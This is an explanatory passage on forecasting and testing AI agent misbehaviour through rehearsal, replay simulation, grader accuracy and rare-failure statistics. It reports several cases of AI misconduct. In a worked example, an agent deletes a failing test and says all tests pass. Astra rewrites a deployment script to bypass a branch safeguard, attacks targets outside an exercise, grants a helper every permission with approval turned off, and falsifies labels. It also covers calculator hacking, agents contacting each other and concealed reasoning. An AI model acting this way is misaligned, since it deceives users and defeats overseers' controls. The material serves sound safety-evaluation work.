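Saving the state involves more than copying files, because a running program also holds information in memory and may have files open. *DeltaBox* (2026) warns that if engineers restore only the files, the program's memory may still hold contents that no longer exist on disk. Agents that use a screen make this harder, because the browser and desktop applications have to be in the right state too. Repeating the agent's earlier commands in a fresh workspace isn't a dependable substitute, because timing and replies from remote services may change the results (*BunshinRL*, 2026).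 Copying also takes time. *Cordon* (2026) runs each command in a temporary copy of the working folder, and its start-up time grows with the folder's size.

The problems a rehearsal can catch depend on how its results are inspected. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) blocks commands on a list of dangerous ones, lets read-only commands through, and takes a snapshot before most others. It restores the snapshot if the command reports an error. This protects the workspace from a half-finished installation, but a command that deletes the wrong folder usually finishes without an error, so the system would keep the result.

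Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, inspects the effects of a proposed command. It runs the command in the agent's own container, with networking switched off, while a tracing program logs the command's requests to the operating system. A filter reduces this log to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords read. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the container keeps its new state, so the command doesn't have to run again. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In one test, the user asked for a database migration, but the migration script also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user wanted.

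The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a seemingly innocent tool would delete or overwrite a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The agent did the damage in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval step and in 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The container added about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, on top of roughly three seconds for the approving model's decision.

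Having a model predict a command's effects takes fewer resources than running the command. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, partly to catch long-term risks that a brief trial run might miss. Wu and colleagues tested prediction instead of observation on their 102 tasks. Harm fell to 3.9%, four fewer tasks than with observation, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of those tasks because the predictions left uncertainty about what the tool would do. An engineer would probably switch off a system that blocked harmless commands that often. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) adds that predictions can be unreliable, and that even a correct one may not change what the agent does.

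Caper observes only one run of the command, so it could miss the damage from a script that might wait a week before acting. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a message that has already left the machine, so Caper blocks attempted connections and records them. As a result, nobody sees how the outside service would have responded.

### One complete test of the coding agent

Suppose the company has used an older agent for six months and wants to know whether the new one can replace it. Its engineers draw 3,000 requests at random from the old agent's sessions. In one request, a developer wrote that the checkout test had been failing since the morning and that a release was due at four. The engineers rebuild the repository in a sealed container as it was when the developer sent that request. They give a copy of the new agent the transcript up to that request, along with the system prompt, tools,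 settings and notes that the new agent will have in deployment.

The copy runs the test, and the container returns a real failure. The copy reads the bug report through a read-only connection and asks in the team's chat whether anyone has changed the tax rates. The old agent never asked this, so the tool simulator writes the reply. The simulator finds a remark about new rates in the original session and answers that they changed on Monday. The copy still can't find the fault, so it deletes the test and submits the change. The simulator confirms the submission and records it, so the copy finds its change in place when it checks. In its closing message, the copy says all tests pass. A grader compares this message with the changed files and flags the run for a deleted test and a misleading report.

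The graders find six deletions of this kind in the 3,000 requests. The forecast is 6.5 / 3,001, or about 0.22%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 0.07% to 0.44%. At a thousand requests a week, the company should expect about two deletions weekly. The company adds an instruction not to remove tests without permission, then tests the agent on 3,000 newly drawn requests, because an instruction written with the first set in mind might not work as well on others. If the second result is good enough, the company deploys the agent and runs the same graders on the agent's real sessions to see whether the forecast was right.

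Some actions are risky enough to rehearse even after this. A month later, a developer finds a password in an old version of a file and asks the agent, now the original, to remove it from the repository's history. A rule in the scaffold holds back any command that rewrites history, so the scaffold takes a snapshot and runs the command with the network closed. The report shows that the command removed the password but also deleted two release labels and tried to send the new history to the shared server. The approver refuses, and the scaffold restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The agent's second attempt keeps the labels and sends nothing, so the approver accepts it.

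The new history still has to go to the shared server, and restoring a snapshot can't undo that once other developers have downloaded it. The engineers first try the transfer on a duplicate of the server. It breaks the nightly build because the build script refers to a version that no longer exists. They fix the script, repeat the trial and approve the real transfer themselves.

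## How well simulated behaviour has predicted real behaviour

The company in the example ends its test by running the same graders on real sessions to check its forecast. Few published studies do this. OpenAI did it for its ChatGPT models, and a group from Imperial College London did something similar for agents that switch lamps on and off in a real home. In both cases, simulation predicted a good deal of the real behaviour, but it also produced large errors that only measurements of real use revealed.

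### Forecasts for ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues tested their replay method on four deployments, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They forecast how often each of the last three models would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave 60 forecasts to compare with real use. Eleven are kinds of content that ChatGPT should not produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task.

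The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as it was with the previous one. The other uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. Because these messages were chosen to be hard, the share of unsafe answers they produce, *x*, is far above the rate in real use, *q*. The researchers therefore fitted a line, log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*, to the results of three earlier models, separately for each kind of misbehaviour, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a rate. A line fitted to three points is a rather weak baseline, and the test set covers only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

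A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. For the nine shared kinds of misbehaviour, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they predicted no change, but the real rate varied between about 0.1 and 5 in 100,000 responses. Replay's one miss concerned sexual content, which it predicted would become less common with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 in 100,000. When smaller changes are also counted, replay's advantage on the nine shared kinds is smaller, with 20 of 27 directions correct compared with 16 for the prompts. Across all 20 kinds, replay predicted the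 direction correctly for about 84% of changes of at least a factor of 1.5.

Exact rates are harder to predict. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the company's forecast of two deleted tests a week were off by that much, the true number would be about 1.3 or 3. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
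|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate tripled and replay predicted almost exactly that increase. The forecasts in the last three rows failed, and the old model's rate would have been a better guess in each case.

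Over all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This makes the forecasts look better than they were, because fabricated facts are around a hundred times as common as extremism in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the 20 published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for using the old model's rates unchanged. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

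### The comparison with no change

Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues had registered as their main hypothesis that replay would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast *f* by how surprising it made the real result, *K* flagged responses out of *N*:

*L*(*f*) = −(1/*N*) [*K* log *f* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *f*)]

Lower scores are better. Averaged over the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay scored slightly worse than the forecast of no change (*p* = 0.66). If neither forecast were better, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two times in three. The score gives most weight to common behaviours, so replay's poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened its score the most. Without that category, replay would have scored better than no change, so a comparison over only 20 categories is weak evidence about which forecast is better.

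Replay had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the larger changes because a developer most needs warning of those. That is reasonable, but the comparison favours replay, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on cases chosen because something changed. Before release, nobody knows which cases those will be, so a developer can only sort them by the forecast. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecast differed from the old model's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

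The predictions of direction were so much better because they compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, so a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates are much too low, but comparing them correctly suggests that little had changed, even though it gets the direction of the small change wrong. The company could do the same by running its old coding agent through the simulation along with the new one.

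Williams and colleagues registered two sets of forecasts, but finished only the first before GPT-5.4 was released. That set, registered on 6 March 2026, did not convincingly beat either competitor (*p* = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against the challenging prompts). After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered the second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

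Replay's April forecasts seemed clearly more accurate than the prompts' estimates (*p* = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found that they had miscalculated the prompts' estimates and entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made replay look better. Correcting them raised the *p*-value to 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation.

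OpenAI's openness about all this makes the study more credible, but the company was still testing its own method on its own models, using private conversations that outsiders cannot check. The same graders labelled both the simulated and the real responses. If a grader misses some kind of lie in both sets, the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

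### Calculator hacking

Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, the disguised use of the browser described earlier. For example, if a user asks for the monthly payment on a loan, the number may be correct, but the user may believe that the model based it on something it looked up. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn reward in training in ways its trainers did not intend.

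Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal something new. When the researchers retrospectively ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it picked out this behaviour, so it would have found the problem before release even though the testers had no category for it. OpenAI thinks realistic conversations can bring out a new model's faults even if the older model never showed them. But this was the only new form of misalignment the company found in these ChatGPT deployments, and it was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the result is only weak evidence that replay would reveal rarer behaviours.

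Replay was much less accurate at predicting its frequency. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied that the problem had almost disappeared when it had tripled. If a forecast for the coding agent were too low by the same factor, two expected deletions a week would be more than forty in practice. Williams and colleagues accept that such errors limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

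### Where the errors came from

A forecast made by replay can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test environment differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2. In the notation introduced earlier, the ratio of forecast to real rate is then a product:

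*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

Both rates in the first bracket come from the same model in the same test environment, so any difference between them must come from the conversations or from chance. The second bracket is the same-model comparison described earlier, which isolates the effect of the environment. The two errors can cancel. If the old conversations halved a rate and the test environment doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors.

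The test environment was the main cause of the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The old conversations can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, so the environment must have reduced the rate to about an eighth of its real value or less. The researchers mainly suspect the mismatch in sampling pipelines mentioned earlier. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, so even a modest difference in how the model could use the browser might have removed many opportunities for it, though the study does not trace the exact cause.

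OpenAI considers this good news, because its engineers can repair a test environment but cannot control what people will ask a new model. That optimism is justified only for small changes between models, such as the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which were similar enough for people to use them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model had an ability that the old one lacked, predictions about that ability could be off by much more than a factor of 2.5.

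Some of this error comes from the passage of time. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January 2026, and the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later suspected that the most recent ones would have worked better. In its release document for GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that such estimates reflect a single point in time, because users' traffic and the company's processing both change.

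### Coding agents

The results for coding agents are encouraging but less complete. Williams and colleagues took Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff, had GPT-5.4 redo the last turn with simulated tools, and compared the result with what it had really done. The rates of misbehaviour agreed, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars". So the tool simulator kept the model's behaviour roughly the same, as well as making the runs look real to a judge.

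This checks the environment, the second bracket in the equation above, but doesn't test a forecast for a new model. It is also easier than simulating a new model, because a model that redoes its own work is likely to repeat more of the recorded tool calls. The researchers could use only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. They also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.4's sessions and found that it misbehaved more in most categories, but they published no rates from GPT-5.5's real use to compare with that forecast.

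OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a newer forecast. The company ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks for Sol to 13.6% for Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

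One flagged run is close to our example. A user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. The company in our example could learn from a single run like this to keep such safeguards where the agent cannot edit them.

Running both models through the same simulation reduces the effect of shared bias, as with harassment. The claim that Astra misbehaves about half as often as the older model is therefore more believable than either model's rate on its own. But the comparison assumes that the simulation affects both models in the same way, and a more capable model may notice or exploit a gap in the simulated tools when the older one would not. OpenAI also regards the result mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because its customers work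 differently.

Real use sometimes reveals failures that the tests missed altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did unwanted things that none of the existing evaluations had captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added safeguards before letting staff use the model again. The account gives no rates, so we can't tell from it how inaccurate the earlier tests were, but it suggests that tests of short tasks are a poor guide to behaviour on long ones.

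To check the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a few of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The company notes that the model might not take the same action again, because of chance and because the situations were imperfectly reconstructed. A known failure may therefore still occur in use even if it does not recur in a replay.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried replay with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts missed the real rates by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private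 conversations. These means are not comparable with the median of 1.5, because large errors pull means upwards. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That result is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, many of which are very short. About two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecast and real rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could use such a forecast to tell a common problem from a rare one, but could hardly use it to tell whether a known problem had become twice as common.

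WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although they were recorded long before that model existed. The simulated and real responses in this comparison passed through the same sampling and safety systems. This is some evidence that the test environment, rather than the choice of conversations, caused the later error with GPT-5.4, but it is weak because the two results concern different models.

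For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. WildChat contains little tool use, so an outsider who wanted to audit the company's coding agent would need a public collection of coding sessions instead. Someone would first have to check that collection against real use.

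Auditors usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. Williams and colleagues found that hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. The effect depends on the behaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a grader that cannot see a model's doubts can hardly tell that the model is hiding them.

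### Lamps that passed in simulation

All these studies concern models that work with text and code. *SimVerity* compares simulation with physical devices, and asks how often something that passed in simulation then fails in reality. The researchers call this the false clearance risk:

FCR = Pr(real trial fails | simulated trial passes)

This error matters most to someone about to release an agent. Earlier work on ToolEmu, the tool simulator mentioned above, had instead examined whether failures found in simulation could plausibly happen with real tools. The closest precedent that the researchers name is a scenario-by-scenario comparison of an automated car's runs in simulation and on a test track.

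Researchers ran matching trials in a smart-home simulator and in a live home, where a program called Home Assistant controlled real lamps. A camera recorded whether the lamps actually changed. Before each session, the researchers checked that the camera could tell "on" from "off" in the room's light, and they didn't count the session if it couldn't. Most trials followed a fixed list of commands, but in 32 an AI agent chose the actions. Every trial in the table passed in simulation.

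| What had to be true in the real home | Failures with fixed commands | Failures with a live agent |
|---|---|---|
| The software showed the new state as soon as the command finished | 240 of 240 | 32 of 32 |
| The software showed it after a set short delay | 20 of 240 | 4 of 32 |
| The camera saw it after a set short delay | 42 of 240 | 12 of 32 |
| The lamp ended up in the right state | 0 of 240 | 0 of 32 |

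The same simulated pass was therefore always wrong under one definition of "success" and never wrong under another. All 42 failures the camera recorded occurred when a command switched a lamp off and the check followed within a quarter of a second. The lamps presumably took a moment to fade, while a simulated lamp changes instantly.

For someone leaving the house, only the last row matters, and there the simulator was right every time. The other rows matter when an agent's next step depends on the result of its previous one. The coding agent has the same problem if its simulator instantly confirms that a new software package is available. In deployment the package may take several seconds to appear, and an agent that moves on immediately would install the old version. Some delays are much longer. When someone switched on a television without using the home's software, the software kept showing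 it as off for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest measurements.

The researchers also tried to predict the simulator's mistakes. From their early trials they calculated how often each kind of pass, such as switching a lamp off, had failed. They used these rates to forecast failures in a new scenario, in which a door sensor triggered a lamp and the passes came from the home's real software with virtual devices attached. They judged the forecasts by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0.

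In the larger round of 96 trials, trusting the simulated pass scored 0.317 and the researchers' forecast scored 0.088, where lower is better. In all eleven sessions across both rounds, their forecast beat one that ignored the kind of success being predicted. But in the larger round, a plain table of the delays measured for each device did better, scoring 0.034. The simulator's errors were regular enough to predict, but only after someone had measured them in the real home.

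### Different agents, simulators and homes

Simulated and real behaviour can be compared only if the agent carries out the intended scenario. One agent, built on a small model running on the researchers' own machine, did so in only 23 of 32 physical trials. It sometimes took other actions or none, so the researchers did not calculate its failure rate.

In simulation, two agents built on the same small model followed the scenarios in 52% to 88% of runs. Connecting one of them to a larger model, Grok 4.5, through its supplier's servers raised the share to 100%. That switch changed the weights, the supplier and the serving software at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the increase. The small model also reached 100% inside a different scaffold, so the model alone did not cause the lower rates.

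A second simulator did not help find the errors. Its results matched the first simulator's whenever both produced one, and both gave passing results for lamps that failed on camera. The second simulator produced no result for the shortest checks because its clock advanced in steps of a tenth of a second. This made its failure rate look slightly lower, even though it had not detected any errors.

Agreement between tests of language models calls for the same caution. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank models from several companies by how often a judge found something wrong with their answers. For 11 models, the order almost matched a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's auditing program. The match might mean that ordinary conversations can reveal the serious misalignment that Petri's invented scenarios are meant to reveal, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may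 mostly reflect common faults, such as factual errors and poor judgement about what to refuse. Neither ranking shows how the models would behave when the stakes are high and real.

*SimVerity*'s main results come from repeated trials in one home, which are not independent evidence about other homes. The researchers ran 200 more trials in an office and a second home with different devices, and found no false clearances in the three properties they could check. The devices at these sites reported a change only after confirming it, so there was no moment when the software could be wrong. The cameras there could not time changes of less than a second, so the researchers could not measure the property that had produced the 42 failures.

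## What the observers can miss

The third premise is that there are enough runs for harm to show up and that the observers recognise it when it does. This premise can fail even if the copy is accurate, the simulation is faithful and the agent hides nothing. In the example, the company found the deleted tests because they were common enough to appear six times in 3,000 requests and because a grader was looking for them. If the failure had been much rarer, or if nobody had described that kind of failure to a grader, the company would probably have missed it.

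### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the company runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

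Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For the company, 3,000 clean requests would still be consistent with one failure in 1,000, or about one a week. After a million clean runs, the failure rate could still be three per million, which is 3,000 a day for a service that handles a billion messages in that time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

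The runs also have to be independent samples of the requests the agent will get in real use. If the company ran 30 requests a hundred times each, it would have 3,000 runs but would know little about how the agent handles other requests.

A failure that occurs once in ten million responses has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million test runs, but it would happen about a hundred times a day in a system that produces a billion responses daily. Small tests can miss failures that are much more common. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of missing this behaviour.

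Measuring how often a failure occurs takes more runs than seeing it once. The limit of OpenAI's replay method is one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so testers would need about ten cases, or two million messages, to measure the rate to within about a third.

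New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to find, because no grader is counting them yet. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses and found no new kinds. They also calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to find it reliably, assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that they would notice any that appeared ten times or more. The risk of missing any of them would be below 5% only if each kind occurred about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, or once in 35,000 responses. At a billion messages a day, a kind just below that threshold could occur more than 28,000 times daily.

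### Sampling risky cases more often

Testers can get more information from the same number of runs by choosing more of the cases where they expect trouble and then correcting for the choice. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. If *d*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* in deployment and *t*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*d*(*x*ᵢ) / *t*(*x*ᵢ)] *h*(*x*ᵢ)

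where *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The fraction is a weight that reduces the influence of cases the testers chose too often.

Suppose 1% of the coding agent's requests concern release scripts, and the engineers think most serious failures will happen there. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about 30 of these. The engineers instead draw 1,500 release requests and 1,500 others. They weight each release request by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each of the others by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the agent fails on 15 release requests and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 15 × 0.02 / 3,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 74% chance of containing no failures.

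The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the engineers guessed which kinds of requests are dangerous. The 1,500 requests of the other kinds produced no failures, but by the 3/*n* rule their failure rate could still be as high as 0.2%, twenty times the estimate. A single failure among them would have made the estimate more than seven times as high.

The same correction works for a model's responses to one fixed request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled responses from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weighted each by how likely the original was to produce it. They made the unsafe version by measuring the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference while the model ran. They also mixed in the original model's token probabilities,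 because the method works only if the unsafe version can produce everything the original can.

Angell and colleagues tested five small, openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When they took only the most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each complying with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%. The reweighted estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

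The method needs access to the model's weights, and it was tested only on single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning. An agent's fifty-step task would be harder. The importance weight for a whole run is a product of ratios, one for each step, so a few runs could easily dominate the estimate.

### Extrapolating from small samples

Another approach is to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. A request can be dangerous even if the model handled it well once, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

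They convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the share of requests *S* that score above *ψ* tends to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For example, they forecast the worst request among 90,000 by finding the score at which *S* is 1/90,000 and converting it back into a probability.

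The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. To save computation, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions instead of every answer that might help. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

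In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts for the worst request were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also tested whether instructions for different jobs and personalities would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instruction in the small sample had made the model prefer the bad option, their forecasts of the frequency of such instructions were off by a factor of about eleven. The Sonnet test used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers note that a model may behave differently when it has to decide for itself what to do.

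The coding agent's company could use this method by running each of its 3,000 requests a hundred times and looking at the ten with the highest deletion rates. That would take 300,000 runs, although Angell and colleagues designed their reweighting partly to reduce the number of runs needed. The forecast would also depend on the line staying straight from a thousand requests to a billion, which is six powers of ten, and Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three.

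### Situations missing from the sample

All these methods assume that the test draws on the same kinds of situation as deployment. The failure rate in deployment is a sum over situations *k*:

*p* = Σₖ *d*(*k*) *f*(*k*)

Here *d*(*k*) is how often situation *k* arises, and *f*(*k*) is how often the agent fails when it does. If the test never includes situation *k*, no number of runs can provide information about *f*(*k*). Reweighting can't fix this because it would mean dividing by zero.

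The clearest case is a hidden trigger. Someone might have planted training data that taught the agent to publish access keys whenever a file contains a certain phrase. If none of the 3,000 requests involves that phrase, the agent will look normal in all of them, however many times the company repeats them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replay can find only failures that occur in the conversations it uses. Testers can look for triggers by red-teaming or by searching the training data, but they can't expect to find one by running more ordinary work.

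Ordinary changes in wording can also trigger harmful behavior. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more persuasive. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. OpenAI describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. A company that tested only with the clearer instructions would badly underestimate the risk when an employee left them out.

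Williams and colleagues write that people's requests change because of new tools, world events and the time of year, as well as the new abilities discussed earlier. A new privacy rule may also change which conversations a developer is allowed to replay.

People also adapt to the system. Attackers change their requests after seeing what the model refuses, and users move a capable model into new kinds of work. The engineers in the example might read every change the agent makes in its first month and hardly any by its sixth, so more of its errors could reach customers even if its error rate stayed the same. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating their forecasts during deployment, using recent requests each time. This would help with gradual changes, but the company would learn about a sudden change only after it had begun.

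### Harm that builds up

Some harm emerges only over many runs. Suppose a slow test keeps failing, and each time the agent raises the test's time limit by 5%. A reviewer could reasonably accept any one of these changes. After fifty of them, the limit is more than eleven times the original, and the test no longer detects that the product has become slow.

A run may also end before the damage starts. In OpenAI's simulation of Astra on internal coding tasks, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour, repair failing tests and merge changes under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. The monitor flagged the permissions, but a monitor that checked only for damage during the run would probably have found nothing wrong.

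When many instances work at once, testers also have to monitor communication between them. OpenAI has begun testing whether agents with separate tasks look for one another. On a set of very difficult hacking exercises, 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and how to contact them. For Astra the figure was under 4%, and the model arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases. But OpenAI says that none of these tests measures communication between agents working for the same user in the same Codex scaffold, although its staff had noticed such communication in internal use. The company in the example would have this arrangement if it ran several coding agents for one engineer.

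### Errors by graders

A clean result may also mean that nobody noticed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial's staff looked for side effects if the trial reported none. In tests of AI systems, automated graders do most of the checking for failures.

If a grader catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *e* of harmless runs, the share of runs it flags is

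*sp* + *e*(1 − *p*)

When failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose the agent leaks a password once in 100,000 runs and the grader wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. Even if the grader catches every leak, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real one. People can check the alarms and discard the false ones, but if a weaker grader misses a leak, nobody is likely to look at it.

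Missed failures also weaken the 3/*n* bound. If the grader catches only a share *s* of failures, a clean result limits the true rate to about 3/(*sn*). In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, no run by Astra or Sol received OpenAI's highest severity rating, which is for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. The 95% limit for each model would be about one run in 18,000 if the monitor caught every such plan, or one in 9,000 if it caught half. OpenAI can't easily tell which figure is closer, because this rating has only appeared as a false alarm or in artificial tests of the monitor.

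The company could estimate *s* for its own grader by planting known failures in some transcripts and counting how many it catches. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so staff should also read some of the runs that the grader passed. But even if they read 300 such runs and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the runs the grader passes could still contain failures. That is more than four times the 0.22% deletion rate the company forecast.

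### When the chain of thought reveals less

Graders sometimes need the chain of thought to recognise misbehaviour, as the earlier results on concealed uncertainty showed. Williams and colleagues warn that graders could lose this evidence if future models reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to obscure their aims.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a substantial loss of visibility into a model's reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. When it does this, observers can see only its actions. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, and it found no sign that the model hides one line of reasoning inside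 unrelated text.

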